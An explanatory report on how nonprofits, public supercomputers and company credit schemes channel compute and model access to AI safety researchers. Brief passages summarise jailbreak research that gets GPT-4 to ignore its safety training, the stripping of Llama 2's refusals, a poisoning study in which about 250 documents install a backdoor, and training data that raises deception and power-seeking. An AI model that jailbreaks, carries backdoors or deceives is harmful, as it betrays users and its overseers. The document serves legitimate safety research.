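# Intermediary organizations as channels for compute and model access in AI safety research

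## What an intermediary does between resource holders and safety researchers

AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of it consists of experiments on AI models, which require access to the model and compute, the processing capacity to train, run or study it. Companies hold most of both at the high end. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024. An intermediary stands between the holder of compute or a model and the researcher, and may fund the work, host the resource, select researchers or vouch for them. Intermediaries include charities that pay for processor time, university projects that run large models for outsiders, public research programmes, and some nonprofits financed by AI companies.

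A university researcher in alignment, the branch of safety research concerned with getting models to do what their developers and users intend, might want to know how a large language model represents truth and falsehood. The model produces each word through a long series of calculations with its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers it learned in training. The researcher wants to stop those calculations partway, read the intermediate values, change a few and see how the output changes. In an example from *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), forcing three neurons in an 8-billion-parameter model to a fixed value changed its answer from "truth" to "lie".

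The researcher cannot do this with a leading commercial model. Companies sell access to such models through an API, an interface that sends a user's request to a model on the company's computers and returns the answer, and commercial APIs do not expose the intermediate values. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models are generally unsuitable for interpretability research, the study of a model's internal workings. Plenty of other safety research, such as testing how a model behaves in conversation, does not require access to internals. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accordingly makes the claim only for some interpretability and alignment work.

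The obvious way around this is to use an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this among the main benefits of open release, since leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and downloading lets poorer groups study models they could never build. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a leading open-weight model of late 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights). The journalist 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, put the weights at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes in a compressed form, and noted that being able to download a model is far from being able to run it. On graphics processors (GPUs) with 80 gigabytes of memory each, the full version needs at least 70 GPUs just to hold the weights, and the compressed version needs 18. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which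 a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more from a cloud company.

The usual unit for allocating compute is the GPU-hour, one graphics processor used for one hour. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Pythia-1B, a small open language model, trained it on 64 GPUs for three days, or 4,608 GPU-hours. Khandelwal and colleagues looked for the fastest settings on academic hardware and found that four GPUs could repeat the training in 18 days, or 1,728 GPU-hours. Academics can therefore make up for a shortage of GPUs by training small models for longer, but this helps much less when a model does not fit into the available memory.

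Researchers seem to adapt to limited resources by studying smaller models. In a sample of 184 interpretability papers, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects. Much better open-weight models were available, and they attribute the use of weaker ones partly to engineering and infrastructure problems. Some researchers may have found a small model good enough for their question, so the figure does not measure how much research was blocked. GPU counts in language research are consistent with this pattern. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found that only 11.7% of 2025 papers that reported a number of GPUs used nine or more.

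### Four functions

An intermediary can help this researcher in four ways.

An intermediary can fund researchers with money or credits. Credits are prepaid use of one company's cloud, model or fine-tuning service and can't be spent elsewhere. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen data. Safety researchers use it, for example, to give a model a flaw on purpose and then try to detect it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* is almost purely a funding arrangement. Each fellow gets $7,000 a year to cover both conferences and compute, and has to find the machines independently.

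An intermediary can run the hardware and host the model for the researcher. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), built by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, keeps large open-weight models loaded on its own processors. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop and sends it to NDIF, which runs it on a copy of the model that many users share. This helps a researcher with four GPUs more than a modest grant would, because it removes the engineering work as well as the expense.

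Selecting means deciding who gets a scarce resource. Every grantmaker does some of this, but an organization can also read applications and select recipients for a company that supplies the compute credits or the model.

Vouching means giving one party grounds to trust another that it has not checked itself. A proposed standards body could do this for AI companies. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies want to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises later press reports that it would certify outside auditors. A certified auditor could then approach any of the three companies without proving its competence again, and the body would not need to own any processors.

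One organisation often does several of these jobs. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit with hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, offers grants, compute and office space through its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* programme, and applicants may ask for any combination. It also selects among applicants, preferring projects whose members will work at a hub in person.

### Where the definition strains

An intermediary is separate from the company that owns the resource, but a company can perform the same functions. In August 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab announced grants of up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its fine-tuning service, to researchers working on the safety of open-weight models (Thinking Machines Lab, *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The company does the funding, hosting and selection itself. Such direct channels are the natural baseline for judging intermediaries,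 since an intermediary is useful only if researchers get something through it that the company would not have given them anyway.

Government institutes can be users of access or intermediaries, because the label depends more on the transaction than on the organisation. *Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) lists national AI safety institutes among the groups to which a developer might grant special access, along with trusted auditors, researchers and the public. An institute that tests a company's model is a user of access, but if it also pays a university group to study models, or arranges computing time for it, it is an intermediary for that group. Britain's AI Security Institute does both kinds of work.

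The same reasoning applies to outside evaluators. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, access like that of its own employees, as FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース12選* (2026) reported. Embedded evaluators like these receive extensive access, but they pass on only their findings to other researchers. A scientist who reads a METR evaluation learns something about the model but still cannot run an experiment on it, so METR is a recipient here rather than an intermediary. It may also vouch publicly for a company's safety claims, which is valuable but does not give other researchers access.

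### The Frontier Model Forum and its AI Safety Fund

The most awkward case is a nonprofit that the resource holders set up and pay for. Several leading AI companies established the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and its members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes it as a "third party intermediary" between them. It resembles a third party in that it is a separate legal entity with its own executive director and does no lobbying. But its members fund it through fees, and their representatives make up its operating board (Frontier Model Forum, *Our mission*). To join, a firm has to show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale (Frontier Model Forum, *Membership*), so a university or a small research nonprofit cannot get a seat on that board by joining.

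The Frontier Model Forum's most important product for outside researchers is the AI Safety Fund, which began in October 2023 with a little over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. At first the Meridian Institute administered the fund independently, which put another intermediary between the companies and the grantees. The first round of grants, in April 2024, went to grantees the fund had approached, for work on new ways to evaluate the abilities and risks of frontier models. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* also records that the fund would pay only for research on deployed versions of models, so a grant did not give researchers access to unreleased ones.

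The second round's calls for proposals, issued in late 2024, covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content. More than 100 proposals came in, and about one in ten succeeded. In December 2025 the Forum named the 11 grantees, who shared more than $5 million. They included the safety organisations Apollo Research and FAR.AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio, Morgan State University and the University of Toronto (the full list is in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). The grants averaged roughly $450,000 or more, about nine times the largest Thinking Machines grant, and were in money, whereas Thinking Machines gives credits.

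The Meridian Institute, which administered the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over between the call and the awards. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the remaining money will go to narrowly scoped projects on urgent bottlenecks. Of the four functions, the fund performs financing and selection, and a grant from it probably works as a mild endorsement, but it does not host anything. The fund became formally less independent in 2025, when a body answerable to the companies replaced an outside administrator. The Forum has described the selection only as "a rigorous review process", so outsiders cannot tell whether the change affected who got money.

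### Structured access and the neutral third party

The idea that someone other than the developer should make decisions about access goes back to Toby Shevlane. His *Structured access* (2022) named a practice that had begun with commercial APIs, in which the developer lets people use a model without letting them download it. The developer must restrict what users may do and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the system. The purpose is to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading while still allowing safe uses.

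*Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane's summary for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), uses OpenAI's GPT-3 as its main example. OpenAI kept the weights, banned uses such as targeted political advertising, monitored how customers used the model and could cut off those who broke the rules. A developer who has published the weights can do none of this afterwards. Shevlane connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are visible, it is too late to reverse them.

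The arrangement described so far did not need an intermediary, since OpenAI ran all of it. OpenAI alone decided which applications of GPT-3 to allow, and Shevlane suggested that governance could be improved by delegating such decisions to "a trusted and neutral third party". This suggestion concerns which applications to permit, a narrower question than which scientists get access. Shevlane added that governments could later rule out certain applications or require developers to let outsiders study models deployed at scale. GovAI has also published a proposal for the US National AI Research Resource, a public programme that supplies researchers with compute, to provide structured access as well.

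Shevlane also wanted deeper access, where researchers would submit code to run against a model and get back only the results, much as medical researchers analyse patient records they may not copy. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, under apc's link to the essay, replied that good research tools are hard to build and even harder to make suitable for outsiders, and that companies may not want to share them. This is a good objection, and it mainly concerns whether developers are willing to do the work. NDIF later built tools of this kind for open-weight models, where no developer had to agree. For closed models, a third party can write the software but still needs the company's permission to run it.

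### Why either side would want one

An intermediary most obviously saves companies time on screening. The AI Safety Fund received a hundred or so proposals, and four companies running separate competitions would each have had to read many of them. An intermediary also adds credibility. Shevlane argued that no company working alone can fully understand the faults of a very large model or convince users that the model deserves their trust. Favourable results from researchers whom the company picked and paid persuade fewer people than results from researchers whom somebody else picked. This benefit shrinks as the intermediary becomes less independent of the company. A body that certifies companies whose customers are AI developers has this problem if the developers design it themselves.

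Liability is a third reason, and the best-documented concern is competition law. Felstead argues that AI companies hesitate to pool compute or test one another's models because they fear regulators might treat cooperation between rivals as an antitrust violation, even where that fear has little basis. A separate body gives them a more formal setting for funding research together, but it does not give them immunity. Felstead wants legislation or official guidance, and expects these to help bodies like the Forum too. Felstead also thinks direct ties between companies allow a deeper exchange of expertise and resources than a convening body does.

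One reason for researchers to use an intermediary is to spend less time on applications. Allen and Taufer point out that nobody reimburses the hours spent on a failed proposal, and that more proposals now fail. The share that the US National Science Foundation funded fell from 26% to 19% in the 2025 fiscal year. This is hardest on scientists with heavy teaching loads and no grant office. Foresight saves applicants some of that time by using a single form for funding, compute and office space. The Cooperative AI Foundation does so by asking for a CV, a two-page proposal and a few short answers.

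The other reason to use an intermediary is to give researchers some independence from the companies. A scientist who relies on one company's credits may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses it. A grant from elsewhere weakens that pressure, but how much depends on where the intermediary gets its own money. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that, in addition to the donors who work at the leading companies, major safety funders such as Tallinn have much of their wealth tied to AI. Chen worries that a crash in AI valuations would therefore also shrink the safety budget. These holdings also mean that a researcher who avoids company money may still depend on the companies' success, though a donor with shares in a company has far less control over a particular experiment than the company that can switch off the API.

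## Shared computers run by nonprofits and governments

Pooled compute is hardware that one body owns or rents and many researchers use. It can help an academic group even without giving it more total computing time. A group that runs its own four GPUs day and night for three months gets 8,760 GPU-hours. On a shared cluster, it could spend the same hours on 64 GPUs in under six days and work with a model sixteen times as large as any that fits on its own machines. This suits safety research, where a group may need dozens of GPUs for one experiment and hardly any while it studies the results.

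### Queues, storage and staff

A cluster consists of many servers, called nodes, on a fast shared network. Researchers log in remotely and write a short script that specifies how many GPUs an experiment needs and for how long. A program called a scheduler starts the job once enough GPUs are free. Large jobs tend to wait longest because all the GPUs they need must be free at the same time.

The scheduler's rules affect how much of a cluster any one researcher can use. The University of New Mexico's *Storage and compute usage policies* describe a common system, fairshare, which tracks each group's use so that no group takes a disproportionate amount. Groups that have used a lot recently go further back in the queue. Clusters also limit how long a job may run. The main queue of Stanford University's *HAI Compute Cluster* allows 24 hours by default and three days at most. The 18-day training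 run that Khandelwal and colleagues calculated for four GPUs would have to be split into at least six jobs there, each saving its progress for the next.

Storage limits can prevent an experiment from running. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which fill 810 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit with its own cluster, gives each user 500 gigabytes and each group one terabyte, according to its *Storage* page. The model therefore exceeds one user's quota, and a group that keeps a copy has 190 gigabytes left. Interpretability researchers could fill that quickly, because saving the main intermediate values at all 126 layers takes about 4 megabytes for each token (a word or part of a word). The remaining space would hold the values for some 46,000 tokens, the length of a short book. The Center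 eases the problem by providing a common area where many groups can read one copy of a model, and by letting users ask for a larger quota.

Staff keep the machines running, install software and help people whose jobs fail. They can also prepare software packages that include the usual AI tools, or a graphical interface for people who have never used a command line. More GPUs alone would not solve the engineering problems that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues pointed to. The team at the University of Cambridge worked for 18 months to get its new Zenith supercomputer ready. The University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* reports that Bristol's supercomputing centre has about 35 staff for close to 4,000 users, or more than 100 users per staff member.

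### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The Center for AI Safety offers its cluster free of charge for research on the safety of machine learning. Its *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* describes 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which would supply about 2.24 million GPU-hours a year if they ran constantly. The Center's website still listed 256 GPUs in September 2025, but by late 2026 it listed 80, which supply at most 700,800 GPU-hours a year. If those 80 are the whole cluster, it has lost more than two thirds of its capacity.

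The Center for AI Safety has also narrowed its intake. It initially invited anybody to apply but warned on its application form that, because capacity was limited, the form was "primarily for professors". It later stopped accepting applications through the form, and by September 2025 it was taking new outside users only if they had a grant for AI safety research from Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. In its *Getting Started* guide, the Center tells students and junior researchers to have their principal investigator contact an administrator for access.

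Under this arrangement, Schmidt Sciences selects the researchers and the Center hosts them on its cluster. The grants come from a $10 million programme that also offers API access from OpenAI, as Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program* reports. The Center no longer has to judge applications, but researchers without a Schmidt grant have no ordinary way to get access. Some grantees were not new to the cluster. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon and Bo Li, one of two grantees in the University of Illinois' *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences*, had each already co-written a paper that the Center credits to the cluster. These two cases do not prove that the programme favours insiders, since people with good safety papers are likely to win safety grants anyway.

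The Center names 16 professors among the researchers it supports. They work at 14 universities, ten in the United States and the rest in Britain, Switzerland, Germany and South Korea. If those 16 shared 80 GPUs equally, each would have five, one more than a typical academic could already use. The list is partial, so the real average is probably lower. At that size, the cluster is mainly useful for short bursts of work on many GPUs.

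Dozens of papers have come out of the cluster. In the best known, Kolter, Andy Zou and colleagues found a way to automatically generate text that gets GPT-4 and other systems to ignore their safety training. They searched for the text on small open-weight models and then found that it also worked on commercial ones, so the cluster contributed to a result about the strongest models of the time without hosting any of them. Another group built a lie detector that uses a model's answers to unrelated follow-up questions after a suspected lie. A third got Meta's Llama 2 to refuse fewer than 1% of harmful requests, on a budget of a few hundred dollars. Other papers are further from alignment, such as one on detecting Android malware. The cluster clearly supported influential research, but a list of papers doesn't show how many of them the same professors would have written using other machines.

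Donors have also paid for smaller shared clusters. Longterm Wiki's *Hofvarpnir Studios* records that the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended $1,443,540 over three years, or about $480,000 a year, for a cluster that Jacob Steinhardt's lab at Berkeley would share with researchers at the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI. This gave a few researchers much steadier access than an open call would, but people outside the two groups could not use the cluster.

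### The UK AI Research Resource

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is far larger and serves every field of research. Its main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 superchips, each of which combines a GPU with a conventional processor. It can supply at most 47.7 million GPU-hours a year, 68 times as many as 80 A100s could. The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* reports around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in the first year, and every call for access drew more demand than the machine could meet. A second machine, Zenith in Cambridge, replaced the older Dawn in October 2026.

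Newcomers usually apply through the Gateway route, described in *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder. A successful project gets no money, but receives up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months. The full award is equivalent to running about 4.6 GPUs constantly for that period. A project that has used over 90% of its hours can ask once for another 50%. One member of the delivery team lightly reviews each application and puts it in one of three tiers. Every two weeks, the available hours go first to the top tier, with priority for people new to AIRR, and then to the middle tier, with a partial lottery if there aren't enough hours. Successful applicants can expect to start about a month after applying.

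Safety research fits Gateway fairly well. UKRI's examples of suitable topics include algorithms that resist adversarial attacks and algorithms that can explain their decisions. But reviewers ask how a project supports the government's industrial strategy or other priorities, which is easier to answer for a medical project than for a study of deception in language models. The project lead's contract with an eligible organisation must last longer than the project, so most independent researchers cannot lead one. Subsidy rules also restrict non-academic organisations. If a small one carries out a feasibility study or industrial research, the compute may make up at most 70% of the project's eligible costs, and the organisation has to cover the rest.

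Larger allocations are harder to get for safety research. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists two other routes: Rapid Access for small and medium organisations, and AI Open Access for big projects.

| Source | GPU-hours | Period | GPUs running constantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, 256 GPUs | 2,242,560 | 1 year | 256 |
| Center for AI Safety, 80 GPUs | 700,800 | 1 year | 80 |
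| AIRR Gateway | up to 10,000 | 3 months | 4.6 |
| AIRR Rapid Access | up to 20,000 | 3 months | 9.1 |
| AIRR AI Open Access, 12-month project | 50,000 to 1,400,000 | 1 year | 5.7 to 160 |
| All of Isambard-AI | 47,724,480 | 1 year | 5,448 |

The largest AI Open Access award is twice the yearly output of an 80-GPU cluster. But according to *AIRR compute opportunity*, UKRI reserves this route for work aligned with the government's "AI for Science" priorities, which include fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technologies. Safety is not on the list, though an applicant might try to fit it under "AI-driven research and scientific discovery". An earlier route called Innovator, which closed in January 2026, offered 50,000 to 150,000 hours and covered new algorithms in general, according to the government guide *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, so safety groups probably had an easier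 case to make. A British alignment researcher who needs more than Gateway offers may do better with a dedicated fund such as the Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute leads.

Researchers have nonetheless used Isambard-AI to produce some of the most interesting safety results from any public machine. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes a project in which Geodesic Research, working with the AI Security Institute, tested whether stories about dangerous AI teach a model to behave badly. The team trained language models from scratch and added invented news, research articles and fiction that portrayed AI positively or negatively. Negative portrayals increased deception and power-seeking, while positive ones reduced them, with a strong effect even when positive material made up just 0.1% of the training data. OpenAI has since used Geodesic's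 data in its experiments.

The other study measured how many malicious documents an attacker must add to a model's training data to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. The AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 were enough across a wide range of model sizes. Researchers had expected larger models to need proportionally more.

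Both experiments required control of the training data from the start, so the researchers could not have used a company's finished model. The experiments are good evidence that public compute can support work that AI companies care about. They are weaker evidence about open access, because a government institute took part in both and the university picked them as two of ten success stories from about 1,000 projects. Bristol does not report how many GPU-hours they used. Among the other eight, a set of financial forecasting models used 50,000 GPU-hours, equal to five Gateway awards, and a project on British languages used more than half a million.

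### The US National AI Research Resource

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) connects researchers with computers, data and AI models that federal agencies, universities and companies contribute. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is turning it into permanent infrastructure (GovExec, 2026). In September 2026 NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up an operations centre. The centre's tasks include a national portal, user support, training and coordination of the providers (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The award thus pays for running the shared resource, while others supply the processors. NAIRR still had no basis in law at that point, although MeriTalk reported that senators from both parties had reintroduced a bill to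 establish it.

According to NSF, the pilot had supported over 800 research projects by September 2026, with help from more than 25 private partners. Bruch counts about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states. The initial call emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" and treated other areas as secondary, according to NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot*. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* lists language model safety and security among the subjects of the first awards, but also the use of satellite images to map permafrost.

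Later priorities were broader. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* lists five subject areas. One combines safety with reliability, security and privacy, and the others are health, infrastructure such as farms and power grids, manufacturing and the environment. Interpretability, security and trust remain among NAIRR's stated goals, but the operations centre's deputy director also linked it to the White House's Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up scientific discovery with AI. NSF and Bruch give totals but don't break them down by subject, so the safety share is unknown. It has probably fallen since the first call, even if the number of safety projects has grown.

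Applying is quick by the standards of research funding. A full request needs a three-page proposal, and NAIRR Pilot (2025) promises a decision within two weeks on smaller, capped start-up requests. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that reviewers typically decide on requests submitted by the 15th of a month by the end of the following month. If a good project needs more than its chosen machine has free, NAIRR moves it to another. The move matters because the machines include not only ordinary GPUs but also Intel Gaudi processors and specialised chips from Cerebras, SambaNova, Graphcore and Groq. Interpretability researchers mostly write their code for Nvidia GPUs, and adapting it to a chip with a different design could take weeks of a small award.

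### Foresight's nodes

The Foresight Institute ties its compute to in-person membership of its San Francisco or Berlin hub. It expects members to work there regularly or come for intensive stretches. Grants in its 2026 call typically ranged from $30,000 to $100,000, and Foresight considered requests for money alone only in exceptional cases. It argues that the value comes from what researchers do together between scheduled events. It also wants to counter the concentration of compute and talent, and one part of the call funds hardware that individuals or communities physically own.

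Individuals can apply to Foresight, which makes it more open than AIRR to researchers without an institution. But applicants who cannot spend time in either city have little chance, and the range of topics is narrow. Foresight gives priority to projects that use AI as their main tool, and this call covered local compute, coordination and accountability, and AI-driven biology, neuroscience and nanotechnology. A conventional interpretability project would have to be reframed to fit. Review takes about three months, compared with one month for Gateway. For a researcher in Berlin who needs a few GPUs and some colleagues, a node could still be better than a much larger allocation on a distant machine.

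### Which experiments fit

A researcher with enough GPU-hours still can't run a model that doesn't fit in the GPUs' memory. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes and runs on a single A100. A 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 gigabytes and needs two. Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eleven for its weights alone. In practice it often needs sixteen, a fifth of an 80-GPU cluster, because A100 servers usually hold eight GPUs and large jobs tend to take whole servers. The weights of the full version of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take up 70 of the 80 GPUs.

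Training a model takes much more memory than running it. A common method stores about 16 bytes for every weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient (which shows how to change the weight to reduce errors), and twelve for a more precise copy and two running averages. Fine-tuning all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model this way takes 128 gigabytes, or two A100s. For Llama 3.1 405B it takes about 6.5 terabytes, or 81 A100s, one more than the Center's 80. Researchers can avoid most of this memory use by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged.

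A modest cluster is therefore well suited to interpretability on models of up to about 70 billion parameters, searching for adversarial attacks, and fine-tuning models with deliberate flaws. It also suits training small models from scratch. Pythia-1B took 4,608 GPU-hours to train, and a Gateway award would cover that twice. A modest cluster is poorly suited to training anything near the size of a leading model. The medical company Prima Mente had a million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI for work that includes a 100-billion-parameter model. Eighty A100s would need 17 months to supply as many GPU-hours, and would do less computation in each one. Shared hardware does not give researchers the weights of closed models, which is presumably why Schmidt Sciences offers OpenAI access alongside the cluster.

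A chip's age matters little for small experiments. Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, runs an 8-billion-parameter model as well as it ever did. But the models most relevant to the frontier have outgrown it. The largest open-weight models went from 405 billion parameters in 2024 to 2.8 trillion in 2026, while an A100 still has 80 gigabytes of memory. insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026) describes an upgrade for which the government bought AMD MI355X chips. These have 288 gigabytes each, so three can hold Llama 3.1 405B's weights and 20 can hold the full Kimi K3.1 Pro. The number of processors in a cluster is therefore a poor guide to its capacity unless their type is also known.

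Compression can keep old hardware useful for longer. At 8 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 405B fits on six A100s instead of eleven. But compression changes the weights slightly, so researchers who study internal values may have to check that a finding also holds in the original model. The A100 also gains less speed from compression than newer GPUs do, because it has no hardware for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic.

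Sharing one loaded copy of a model among many users, as the National Deep Inference Fabric does, saves far more memory. Bristol is preparing a service that will run models on Isambard-AI for a wide range of users. If the service returns only the models' answers, as such services normally do, it will help people who test how models behave, but interpretability researchers will still have to load their own copies.

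## Cloud, API and fine-tuning credits

Credits let a researcher use models or machines without owning hardware or waiting in a cluster's queue. A company adds a prepaid balance to the researcher's account and deducts its normal price for each request to a model or each hour on a rented GPU. Credits can also pay for closed commercial models, which no university cluster can host.

Credits pay for one supplier's services and usually expire. A cash grant is more flexible because it can also cover a salary, a rival supplier's bill or a set of GPUs. Donated hardware can't cover a salary, but it keeps working after the grant ends and runs any model that fits in its memory.

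Credits cost a company less to give than their face value. Suppose that a dollar's worth of requests costs the company 40 cents to serve, and that recipients leave a quarter of their credits unspent. An award of $50,000 then costs the company $15,000. The saving is smaller when the company is short of processors, because a free request may displace a paid one. Some recipients may also become paying customers later.

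In a direct scheme, the company chooses who gets the credits, while in a pass-through scheme it gives them to an intermediary, which awards them by its own criteria. Researchers get Amazon Web Services credits this way through the Alignment Project, and OpenAI access through Schmidt Sciences. The company still runs the service and enforces its terms.

### Direct awards

Through OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program*, researchers can apply for up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for 12 months on any publicly available model. The suggested subjects include alignment, robustness, misuse, fairness and the effects of AI on society. They also include interpretability, though the API is poorly suited to it because it doesn't expose a model's intermediate values.

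Applicants to OpenAI's Researcher Access Program must belong to a university or other research organisation, or work for a nonprofit that does research, and must be in a country where OpenAI offers its API. OpenAI particularly wants to support people with little money or institutional backing. According to the *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, staff review applications four times a year, and successful applicants usually get credits four to six weeks after a review ends. Someone who applies just after one review could therefore wait about four and a half months, compared with roughly one month for a Gateway award on Britain's public supercomputers.

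Researchers who run out of credits can apply again and describe their progress. OpenAI will not extend expired credits or transfer them when a researcher changes university. The rule against transfers is awkward for a scheme that encourages early-career applicants, who tend to change institutions often.

Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program has a narrower purpose, giving free API credits for research on AI safety and alignment. In 2025 Anthropic described it as a high-volume programme and said it could not offer participants non-public or experimental models. OpenAI's scheme has the same restriction. Both schemes save researchers money on products that any customer can buy, but don't give them deeper access.

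Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker grants pay for fine-tuning and are up to 50 times as large as OpenAI's. The company announced them soon after releasing its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It published a list of experiments it would like to see but is open to other proposals.

One suggested experiment would fine-tune a model to defend computer systems better, then measure how much the training helps defenders and how much it helps attackers. The help to attackers is hard to measure because the model may suppress its new attacking skills, and an attacker might bring them back with a little more training. Another would test whether a model's safeguards survive later fine-tuning, including by attackers who use methods the designers did not prepare for. A third concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour far outside it. Thinking Machines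 wants to know whether ordinary training data could cause this by accident.

Such studies use up credits quickly because they need many training runs. A team that tests one safeguard against ten attacks, on three sizes of model, with five repeats of each, has to fine-tune 150 times. The largest Tinker grant would provide about $333 for each run and its tests, which may be plenty for a small model but too little for a very large one.

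Cloud companies such as Google and Amazon have long given credits to academics in many fields. These credits typically pay for rented GPUs and storage, so a safety researcher can load any open-weight model that fits on the GPUs and read its internal values. But the researcher has to set up the machines and remember to switch them off, because a rented GPU costs the same when it is idle.

### What an award pays for

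A researcher might want to know how often an AI agent ignores an instruction to leave certain files alone. The researcher writes 500 tasks and runs each one 20 times, since a model may behave differently on each attempt. If each of the 10,000 runs uses 50,000 tokens, the experiment needs 500 million tokens.

OpenAI's largest award, $1,000, covers the experiment only if the price averages $2 or less per million tokens. A $50,000 award would cover it at any average price up to $100. The average depends on the model and on the share of output tokens, because companies usually charge more for output than for input. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, with output making up a fifth of the total, the average is $5.40. The experiment would then cost $2,700, and OpenAI's award would cover 37% of it.

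| Average price per million tokens | Cost of the experiment | Runs per task that $1,000 buys | Full experiments that $50,000 buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $250 | 80 | 200 |
| $2 | $1,000 | 20 | 50 |
| $5 | $2,500 | 8 | 20 |
| $10 | $5,000 | 4 | 10 |
| $20 | $10,000 | 2 | 5 |

Researchers cannot spend Tinker credits on OpenAI's models, so the two awards are not interchangeable. But the table shows how much less a $1,000 award buys on more expensive models, which are often the most capable ones.

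Whether fewer runs are enough depends on how common the behaviour is. If the agent touches the forbidden files in 10% of runs, a single run of each task gives the average rate to within about 2.6 percentage points. That takes 25 million tokens, which cost $250 even at $10 per million tokens. Rare failures are much more expensive to study. If the agent touches the files once in 1,000 runs, the full experiment should produce about ten cases. At the same price, $1,000 buys 2,000 runs, with a 14% chance that none of them shows the behaviour.

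Agents can also use far more tokens than their final transcripts contain, because an agent's software usually sends the whole history back to the model at each step. If 25 steps add 2,000 tokens each, the final transcript is 50,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 650,000. Companies often discount repeated text, but a researcher who budgets from the length of the transcript could still run out of credits well before the work is finished.

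Rate limits, which cap how much an account can use per minute, add a delay. At 30,000 tokens a minute the experiment would take more than 11 days, and at two million about four hours. Researchers on OpenAI's lowest tier must register a payment card before they can ask for a higher limit, even though the credits cover their bill.

An open-weight model on a public cluster may be a much better deal. If eight GPUs together process 5,000 tokens a second, they finish 500 million tokens in about 28 hours, using 222 GPU-hours. A full Gateway award of 10,000 GPU-hours would cover that 45 times. A researcher whose question doesn't depend on a particular closed model should probably apply for public compute first, if someone on the team can run the model.

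### NVIDIA's pledge to British researchers

NVIDIA has promised British safety researchers far more than any of these schemes offers. In a press release of 13 October 2026, carried by Targeted News Service, it announced "a compute donation valued at $250 million over five years". That averages $50 million a year, which would pay for a thousand of the largest Tinker grants and is nearly ten times what the AI Safety Fund's 11 grantees shared in its second round.

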